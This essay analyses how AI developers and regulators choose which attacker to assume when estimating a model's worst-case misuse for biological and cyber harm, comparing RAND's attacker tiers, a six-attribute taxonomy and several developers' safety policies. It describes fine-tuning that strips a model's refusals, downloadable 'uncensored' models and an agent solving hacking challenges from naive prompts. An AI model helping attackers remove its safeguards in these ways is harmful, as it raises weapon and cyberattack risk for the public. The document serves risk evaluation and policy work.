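# Choosing Which Attacker to Assume When Measuring an AI Model's Maximum Threat

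## Why does a model's maximum threat depend on who is attacking?

An AI model's maximum threat is the most dangerous performance that a person or group could get from it after working to improve it for a harmful purpose. Developers of the most capable models and some government institutes try to estimate this before a release, mostly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The estimate depends heavily on the attacker. A student with a laptop, a criminal group with a million dollars and a state intelligence service can start from the same model and end up with very different tools. Testers have to choose which attacker to imitate, and developers have not agreed on one.

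### Getting hold of a model and changing it

A trained language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training and that determine its output. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download and run locally. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses "open-weight" the same way. A law firm could run such a model on its own computer, and nobody outside the firm would see its questions. With API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, as with an ordinary chatbot, and the developer can monitor the traffic, block some requests or close the account.

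James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that an open-weight release is irreversible: the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or repair their safeguards. Other forms of access fall between open weights and a fully closed model. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful retraining, lists the ways an attacker can obtain and modify a model: downloading an open one, buying one on a commercial marketplace, or sending training data to the fine-tuning service that some developers offer for their closed models.

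Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, which changes its weights. An attacker can use it to remove a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. The version meant for the public scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, the model outscored human experts on those questions but still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will modify that version.

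Adaptation is a wider term than fine-tuning and covers anything someone does to a finished model to make it better at a task. It also includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a command line, software that leads the model through a long job step by step, and repeated attempts. It is usually called elicitation when testers do it to find out how much a model can do, for example by giving the model a Python interpreter so that it can check its calculations before answering. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would have done. The Institute adds that attackers differ in their ability to apply these techniques, in their expertise at writing prompts and judging answers, and in the computing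 power they can get.

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it. In one design, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes for the industry, novices work through a simulation of the task with or without the model, and testers compare the groups' success rates. These results can go out of date quickly. In an earlier experiment at RAND, an American research organisation, people spent up to eight hours on practice hacking challenges with the help of the leading chatbots of August 2025, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real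 hacking knowledge. The second test used newer models and different agent software, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also had no group of novices, so it is indirect evidence of uplift.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, explains such thresholds as if-then rules. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use CBRN weapons, the developer adds security measures, limits on use and live monitoring. A developer who adopts this rule has already chosen novices as the attackers to assume.

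### The maximum as a formula

Let M be the model and a the attacker. The maximum achievable threat is the highest success rate on a dangerous task over all the adaptations that the attacker can afford and carry out:

T(M, a) = max p(M, x), over all x in X(a)

Here x is one complete adaptation: the data, the training run, the tools, the prompts and the number of attempts. p(M, x) is the probability that model M completes the task after that adaptation. X(a) is the set of adaptations that attacker a has enough money, computing power, data, time, skill and access to carry out. The "max" means taking the adaptation in that set with the highest probability of success.

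An attacker who can make more attempts is more likely to succeed. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent tries and the attacker can recognise a success, five tries give about a 5% chance of at least one success, and a hundred tries give 63%. Zhang asks whether five or a hundred better reflects what a given attacker can sustain. The answer depends on the attacker's time and money.

If one attacker can do everything that another can, and more, then X(a) is larger and T is at least as high. Without a specified attacker, the "max" has no definite set to range over. If that set included every adaptation that anybody could ever make, then with enough money it would include so much additional training that the result would in effect be a new model, and its score would reflect the money far more than M. Even Wallace and colleagues, who set out to study the worst case, limited their attacker. It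 has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a large computing budget, but cannot build a model of the level of gpt-oss from scratch. The attacker in *Token Buncher* is weaker, with enough computing power for fine-tuning but not for the heavier stages of training that Wallace and colleagues allow. A defence that holds against the *Token Buncher* attacker may well fail against theirs.

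The same problem arises in research on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence against distillation is "only meaningful relative to a concrete attacker". The paper specifies an attacker by how many queries they can send, how many distinct prompts they have, and what they can see and do through the API. It treats computation on the attacker's own machines as free, which is reasonable where the provider controls only the queries. This would be a poor assumption for fine-tuning an open-weight model, where the attacker's own computation can be a large part of the cost.

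An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a developer sets its threshold at a 30% success rate on some dangerous task, and that the best adaptation at each of three budgets gives these results:

| Attacker's adaptation budget | Highest success rate | Against the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | Below |
| $100,000 | 10% | Below |
| $5 million | 45% | Above |

The weights are identical in all three rows. A developer that assumes either of the smaller budgets correctly finds the model below the threshold, and one that assumes $5 million correctly finds that the model needs stronger protections. A tester who stopped at $100,000 could not have predicted the last row from the first two, because a hundredfold increase in budget had raised the result by only eight percentage points. Real policies are seldom this precise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes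 that developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds. The choice of attacker matters just as much when the threshold is vague, but the disagreement is harder to see.

Nobody can try every adaptation in X(a), so the best score a tester finds is only a lower bound on T, and how close it is to the true value depends on the tester's skill. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, treats testers as stand-ins for attackers, which means the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, so it can stand in for them, but no team can represent the entire machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving. A developer that keeps the weights on its own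 servers can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to what it finds. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer respond in this way, so the attacker to assume is a future one with the methods available then.

### RAND's five tiers of attacker

The most detailed ready-made scale of attackers comes from computer security. RAND published it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing the theft of models, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. It sorts operations by "operational capacity" (OC):

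| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in the field | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
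| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The scale is cumulative, so each tier can do whatever the tiers below it can. RAND warns that the tiers' titles are only intuitive examples and that the definitions override them. One person with $5,000 belongs in OC2, even if they call themselves a syndicate.

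In the invented example, $1,000 is the ceiling of OC1, $100,000 falls within OC3, and $5 million requires an OC4 operation. The model would cross the 30% threshold somewhere between $100,000 and $5 million. If the success rate rose by equal steps each time the budget doubled, the crossing would come at about $0.9 million, just within reach of a well-funded criminal group. But the rise may not be that smooth, and the tiers are too coarse to show where the crossing falls. The budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3 and again between OC4 and OC5, so a tester representing OC3 has to choose a sum anywhere from just over $10,000 to $1 million.

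RAND's scale also fits the adaptation of models imperfectly in other ways. Its budgets cover a whole operation to steal something, while an attacker who adapts a model also needs money for the attack that follows. OC3 includes disgruntled employees, who may have almost no money but can walk into the building. That access matters a great deal for theft, but hardly at all for a model that anyone can download. RAND also notes that a state can spend far less on one more attack than on developing the full capability, because it already owns the tools and employs the staff. A dollar figure alone will therefore tend to understate what states can do.

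### Zhang's six attributes

Ranking attackers on a single scale also means assuming that money, skill and patience rise together, and often they do not. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Each attacker arrives with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, materials, staff or an audience, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. For instance, it can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may gain from that explanation, but a novice with no centrifuges gets no closer to a weapon.

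Zhang, in what began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives each kind of rung its own scale. He derives six attributes from earlier work on terrorism, weapons and computer security, and divides each into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Meaning | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in running and changing AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
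| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from AI | None of relevance | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money for buying what is missing | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
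| Time horizon | Length of preparation and attack | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Fine-tuning first appears in the fourth of the five tiers of technical sophistication. Zhang bases the boundaries between budget tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Few cases exist at the upper end, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

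Two example profiles show why it helps to describe attackers by separate attributes. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory for several months on less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals with good AI skills and between $50,000 and $1 million, but little knowledge of their targets and only days to work. These attackers need different tests, even though both might be called "moderately capable". The researcher needs little explanation of biology, so a suitable test would use participants with real expertise and measure whether the model helps them to plan. A test for the criminals would measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and lowers the skill needed for particular methods of attack.

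The tiers still leave room for judgement, and two testers could easily code the same attacker differently. Zhang writes that the researcher has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which sounds like the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the profile places this person one tier higher, among people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but the profile gives them the tier for attackers who own theirs. Readers can find such discrepancies in a written profile, but not in the phrase "moderately capable". Several developers promise in their policies to test against realistic attackers. Zhang replies that "realism is an actor-relative property", so nobody can check the promise until the developer has described the attacker.

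### The person who adapts and the person who uses

So far the attacker has been one party, who both improves the model and applies it. These can be different people. The formula then needs another term, u, for the user:

T(M, a, u) = max p(M, x, u), over all x in X(a)

The adapter a determines which versions of the model can exist. The user u affects how often a given version leads to success, because the user has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do whatever the model cannot.

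The division of labour is already common. As Wallace and colleagues observe, people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a user who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to fine-tune one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks and so lower the skill a buyer needs. Whoever adapts the model pays for the fine-tuning once, and everyone after that pays only for the download and the electricity or rented hardware. In the invented example, if somebody spends $5 million on the model and posts the result, an attacker with $1,000 no longer starts at 2%.

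But the same attacker would not necessarily reach 45%, because that figure may assume a competent operator. Evidence conflicts on how much the operator's skill still matters. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found many complaints from beginners that AI tools gave them nothing useful, and concluded that producing anything of value with the tools still takes substantial expertise. The challenges that Sperisen and colleagues gave to Claude Code suggest that expertise matters less, since almost none went into the prompts. The two findings are partly compatible because, as Sperisen and colleagues caution, a practice challenge has a known solution and no defender, whereas a criminal has to find a victim, stay hidden and get paid. Forum posts also come only from people who chose to post, and they can lag behind the newest agents. It seems likely that the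 user's skill matters less than it did in 2025 for short technical tasks, but still matters a good deal over a whole criminal operation.

Testing a model against a threshold about novices can therefore require an expert attacker. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that a novice probably lacks the expertise to build some of their biological training data. They kept the data because it helps estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. That is the right choice if novices can download what experts have made, but the test would overstate the threat if each novice had to do the fine-tuning alone.

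## Which attackers do developers' policies and official rules assume?

A developer usually describes its attackers in a frontier safety policy, a public document that sets capability thresholds and lists the protections that go with them. Twelve developers had published one by 21 April 2026. Zhang went through all twelve and copied out every phrase that describes an attacker in the passages on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe none. The other eight range from a beginner in biology to a state:

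| Developer and date of policy | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| G42, February 2025 | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" | "Even a determined actor" |
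| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | From "low and moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | No attacker, only a comparison with the work of expert teams |
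| Microsoft, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled" person with a science or engineering education; an expert with a PhD | From "a low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "'novice' actors", experts, terrorists | "unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |

The phrases quoted in the table come from different parts of the policies. Some are part of a threshold, while others concern how well the developer must guard the weights, so the attacker they describe is not always the one the developer tests for. Eight of the twelve policies were more than a year old when Zhang surveyed them, which is old for this field.

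In biology, most developers consider attackers with little training in the field. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, G42, Magic and Meta all do, and several also consider experts. Google DeepMind describes its attackers by their resources and does not specify their skill.

Developers assume different attackers for cyberattacks. Microsoft starts with a low-skilled attacker and Amazon with a moderately skilled one, while OpenAI mentions professional hackers and Google DeepMind mentions states. Meta asks whether a model can make, with much less time or money, discoveries that would take expert teams a month or more. That measures how hard the task is but doesn't specify who would be instructing the model. Suppose a model helped state hackers work twice as fast but was useless to a student. It would worry a developer that assumes a state attacker, but a developer that considers only a moderately skilled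 individual could approve the model.

Developers sometimes use different words for similar attackers. Anthropic describes someone with a science degree and no laboratory experience as having a "basic technical background". OpenAI could call the same person a "novice" if the degree is relevant, and Microsoft calls them "medium-skilled". The companies' examples don't show that Microsoft assumes a stronger attacker than the other two, although its label suggests it.

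### Why biology starts with novices

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The company reasoned that a model able to help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use CBRN weapons could greatly increase the number of people capable of such harm. It saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The argument depends on the fact that there are far more science graduates than weapons experts.

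Zhang quotes a related reason from Google DeepMind, which expects attackers with low to medium resources to get the most CBRN uplift from a model. Google DeepMind adds that these attackers are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as a group in OC3, RAND's tier for cybercrime syndicates. This matters for how well a developer must guard a model, because the people who would gain most from a stolen copy probably couldn't steal it.

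Uplift and maximum achievable threat can be highest for different attackers, though. A state weapons programme would get further with a given model than a student would, so T(M, a) is higher for the state. But the state could have done much of the work without the model, while the student may have been able to do almost none of it, so the student's uplift may be larger. A developer who builds a threshold around novices is looking for the largest uplift and could miss the greatest threat that any attacker could achieve with the model.

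Anthropic treats cyberattacks differently because they may be easier to defend against. In its 2025 policy, it set no cyber threshold and promised only to keep assessing the danger. It thought stronger protections might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that for chemical and biological weapons, unlike for hacking, it is hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the risks.

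Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has no cyber threshold. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He accepts that one can argue cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them. That seems right when choosing which attacker to assume. Without a threshold, the policy does not commit Anthropic to assuming any particular hacker when it tests a model, although the company may well test for several.

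### How Anthropic's second biological threshold changed

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one has concerned people with basic technical backgrounds in every version since March 2025. The higher one is about stronger attackers, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice:

| In force from | Attacker | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | Substantially improve their ability to develop CBRN weapons, for example through novel designs, faster work or much lower technical barriers | No minimum |
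| February 2026 | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | "a well-resourced team" | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The February 2026 version dropped the word "state". A private group with expert help now counted if it could cause enough damage. The threshold also no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it excluded any weapon whose effects would not exceed those of past catastrophes.

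This covered many more attackers on paper than in practice. In its February risk report, Anthropic writes that it is focusing on moderately well-resourced weapons programmes, and it cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret ones exist. States therefore remained central, and the company would consider smaller groups and individuals only once AI was capable enough to make that threat plausible. Anthropic describes it as highly unlikely that a programme would attempt a novel weapon, succeed and then deploy it, but it still gives the threat priority because the possible damage is so large.

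By then Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the higher threshold. According to Zhang, it acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest public model, could assist "moderately-resourced state programs". It warned that clearly ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". The phrase about state programmes comes from the 2025 threshold. In the same month, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the new threshold and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

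The uncertainty comes from mixed test results. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, which stand in for work on novel weapons, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 and people with PhDs scored 0.14. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. Other results were more reassuring. In a trial, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus that contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would be enough to rule the danger out. Expert testers found that the model made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas.

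How much weight each of these results deserves depends on the attacker. A programme that has good ideas but lacks staff would benefit from speed, while a team with plenty of staff but no leading scientist would need the ideas. Anthropic concedes in the risk report that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, so its tests could give only general indications.

Anthropic settled that question in its May 2026 rewrite by choosing the team that lacks a leading scientist. A footnote in the policy gives an example of a well-resourced team, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. The baseline for "otherwise" is, for example, a world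 with only the best AI models of 2023, so help from later models does not raise it.

This wording leaves out a state that already employs such specialists. A model cannot replace an expert the programme already has, but it could make that expert much faster. The March 2025 version explicitly counted "substantially accelerating existing processes", and acceleration would arguably have counted as significant help in February 2026 as well. This gap matters because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, reports uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons development by attackers with existing expertise. That uncertainty no longer affects whether the model crosses the threshold.

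In the system card, Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of what the threshold had always meant, and believes its earlier arguments that models had not crossed it would still work. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. In his later post, thezvi accepts a model replacing scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

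The critics are right that the threshold now counts a much narrower kind of help. But it is not "strictly harder" to cross, because two other changes make it easier. The harm now has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, where previously it had to be far greater, and the team is now well resourced rather than moderately resourced, so it needs less from the model. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. Still, "clarification" is a poor description of a change that removes a whole class of attackers, and Anthropic itself wrote in the policy's changelog that the update "revises" the threshold.

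Anthropic also did little new testing alongside the rewrite. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert testers or uplift trials, because it considered the model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had judged to be below the threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, questions whether this was enough, because the threshold had changed and Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests. Opus 4.8's lead on one of those, predicting how RNA sequences function, was small (0.786 to 0.768), and Mythos Preview did better on most of the other tests. The objection about the threshold is stronger, because automated tests of separate skills provide little evidence about whether a team could complete an entire project without a world-leading specialist.

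Version 3.4 keeps the May wording. In the risk report that followed in August 2026, Anthropic still did not claim that its models could replace the scarce experts and again rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty, according to a news story carried by Webull.

Crossing the higher threshold also has different consequences now. In 2025, Anthropic expected it to require a new, stricter set of protections called ASL-4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would instead cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 set. That set includes filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that the company commits to at least ASL-3 for its biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. Anthropic includes the stricter measures only in its recommendations for the whole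 industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

A filter designed to stop a novice can concentrate on a fairly narrow set of requests about known weapons, but an expert team working on a novel weapon would ask many of the same questions as an ordinary laboratory. Anthropic warns that blocking every use such a team might make of a model could seriously hold back beneficial life sciences research, and it is not sure that the benefit to society would justify that loss. Even a developer that has no doubts about the danger therefore has a reason to be cautious about assuming a stronger attacker.

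### What official rules ask for

Governments have mostly left the choice of attacker to developers. Zhang observes that they have so far addressed CBRN and cyber misuse largely through transparency requirements. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage risk, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation. Neither requirement makes a developer change which attacker it assumes. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026 describes the same attackers as its voluntary policy did at the time, namely expert-backed teams and people with basic technical backgrounds.

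The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for them to test dangerous models with state-of-the-art elicitation, and to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk. In the formula's terms, testers should search at least as much of X(a) as the attacker could. But the developer writes the risk scenarios and so largely decides who a is. A developer who assumes a lone novice can meet the requirement with much less effort than one who assumes a state.

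The code requires developers to be more explicit about who might steal their models than about who might misuse them. On security, they have to state which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect given what their models can do now and are likely to do later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers start by identifying who might misuse a model and how. Like the EU code, it doesn't define a standard attacker with a fixed budget and level of skill, so two developers could follow either document carefully and still get results that aren't comparable.

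### Can anyone check a promise of realism?

OpenAI aims in its tests "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Microsoft writes that the resources applied to elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to account for money and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Zhang compares these promises with the descriptions of attackers in the same policies and asks what makes somebody an expert, what counts as well resourced, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Many of the policies contain no answers to these questions.

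Microsoft's promise is hard to check because the cyber attackers in its policy range from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert. If Microsoft spent $50,000 on adapting a model before testing it, a reader of the policy could not tell whether it had kept the promise, because on RAND's scale that sum would be generous for an amateur but trivial for a top state operation.

Zhang's evidence against Anthropic is weaker. He counts the company among those promising realism because of a sentence in its policy about "what sorts of actors" a developer should address. That sentence explains why Anthropic no longer lists specific protections for future models in advance, and does not concern how hard testers should try. Anthropic made a much clearer promise in the 2025 version, which required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough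 resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Anthropic also told them to assume that attackers might bypass its safeguards or steal the weights, to test versions without safety training, and to consider fine-tuning, software tools and expert prompting.

That version required testers to allow for future improvements that were "widely accessible", which it defined as available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The same elicitation rule applied to both thresholds of the time. This limit is sensible for the threshold about novices but looks too low for the one about state programmes, since a state may well have both the infrastructure and the confidential information.

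Anthropic's testing rules have become less exact since 2023. Its original policy that year said testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. Version 3.4 contains neither rule. In it, the company promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and explains that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider with access to the records could in principle have checked whether testers met the 1% figure, but nobody can check whether they made a "significant effort".

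Anthropic's description of the attackers it assumes has become somewhat clearer over the same period. When Zhang did his survey, the company had not explained what "moderately resourced" meant, but a month later it added the footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Of Zhang's six attributes, the footnote covers money and knowledge of the field, and implies a team of some size. It does not mention laboratories, the time available or skill with AI models. Time and skill matter most for adaptation, because skill determines whether the team can fine-tune a model at all and time limits how many attempts it can make.

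In 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, described its assumed attacker more precisely than any of the larger companies in the survey. It assumed a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, so a tester could reproduce the budget and an auditor could check whether the tester had spent it. The profile does not fit any single tier of RAND's scale, because the budget is the maximum for criminal syndicates but the skill and headcount belong near the bottom. A precise profile is not necessarily realistic, and it is unclear whether many such undergraduates exist.

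Zhang proposes borrowing a practice from medicine and economics, where researchers often publish their analysis plan before running a trial. A developer would likewise publish the attacker's attributes before testing a model, so it could not later pick an attacker to suit the results. This would answer Anthropic's complaint about outdated methods, since the attacker's budget and skill could stay fixed while testers used current techniques. A developer could still choose a weak attacker, but critics could see the choice and object to it.

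Zhang points out that most of the detailed disclosures come from companies that keep their weights private. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to disclose, because they cannot recall what they release, but so far they have disclosed the least. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major Chinese open-weight developers, have largely not made such disclosures.

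## Do many novices or a few experts add more biological risk?

Most developers start their biological thresholds with people who have little training, because there are so many of them. Experts are far rarer, but each one starts much closer to a working weapon. One way to compare the two is to add up the harm that a model would contribute, on average, through each group of possible attackers:

Expected added harm = sum over all groups g of N(g) × q(g) × Δp(g) × H(g)

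N is the number of people in the group, and q is the chance that a given member tries to cause mass harm in some period, such as a year. Δp is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. H is the harm if the attempt succeeds, for instance in deaths. The formula keeps q and H fixed, but a model could also lead more people to try or to choose a deadlier weapon. In that case, q and H would each need one value with the model and another without it.

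Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, but calculating the total added risk requires the difference between success rates with and without the model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and an expert's from 20% to 40%. The ratio is ten for the novice and two for the expert, but the model adds 0.009 percentage points to the novice's chance and 20 to the expert's. If people in a group can succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, although the difference may still be tiny.

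### The arithmetic for novices

Suppose one person in a million wants to kill millions of people and will try if given the chance. The United States has roughly 300 million inhabitants, so it would contain about 300 novices with this intent. It has about 200,000 people with PhDs in biology, so the expected number of experts with this intent is 0.2, or a little under one chance in five that even one exists. These novices outnumber the experts by 1,500 to one. Experts would contribute as much to the sum only if Δp × H were 1,500 times higher for an expert than for a novice.

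That condition is hard to meet, because a model can't add more than 100 percentage points to anyone's chance of success. If a successful attack does equal harm either way, experts can add as much risk as novices only when the model adds less than about 0.07 points to a novice's chance. If the model adds ten points to an expert's chance, the two groups add equal risk when it adds about 0.007 points, or 1 in 15,000, to a novice's.

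But a novice's added chance could well be that small, because making and using a biological weapon takes many steps and a failure at any of them can end the project. The invented example below assumes ten independent steps and equal harm. It also includes an assumed three million people with some university training in biology.

| Group | People with the intent | Chance of success at each step, without and with the model | Added chance of completing all ten | Expected added successes |
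|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 30%, 40% | 0.01% | 0.030 |
| Some university training | 3 | 60%, 70% | 2.2% | 0.067 |
| PhDs | 0.2 | 80%, 85% | 9.0% | 0.018 |

Novices add more risk than PhDs here, but the people in between add more than either. This order is sensitive to the assumed chance of success at each step. If the model raises a novice's chance from 20% to 30%, instead of from 30% to 40%, the figure for novices falls from 0.030 to 0.0017, even though the number of novices is the same. That is about a tenth of the figure for PhDs. Whether novices add more risk than PhDs therefore depends at least as much on how often they fail at each step as on how many of them there are.

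It also depends on intent being equally common in every group, which nobody has measured. If biologists were ten times as likely as other people to attempt an attack, the 1,500 would shrink to 150. The assumption of equal harm is also doubtful, because an expert may be able to make a more harmful weapon. If an expert's weapon were ten times as deadly, the bottom row would count for 0.18 and exceed each of the other two.

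Everyone in the example also works alone. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and so turn information from a model into practical ability. One expert in such a group can make up for what many novices lack. Chan and colleagues add that even a modest improvement could matter a good deal to a state, which has the specialist staff and advanced laboratories to exploit it.

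### Do experts benefit first?

An expert knows what to ask a model and can often recognise a wrong answer, so as models improve, experts should reach a dangerous level of performance before novices do. If this is right, a trial in which novices succeed is a late signal, because experts will already have been getting useful help for some time.

Experts start closer to being able to carry out a biological attack, so almost by definition they will reach that point first. The evidence is mixed on whether they also gain more from a model. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people who had biology PhDs and 50 students. With the model, accuracy on questions about creating a biological threat rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the PhDs and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may gain more than complete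 novices, and that experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Several of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in April 2026 independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One expert cautioned that it may only seem that way because people miss the model's errors outside their own field.

If novices succeed in a laboratory only after the risk has already grown, a developer who waits for that signal will act too late. Anthropic has not waited for it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company finds it hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, and it applies the corresponding protections anyway. The objection applies more strongly to a developer who releases a model because a trial on novices found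 no effect.

Supporters of the expert view also cite past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, to a senior scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. These cases show that trained people sometimes attack, so q is not zero for experts.

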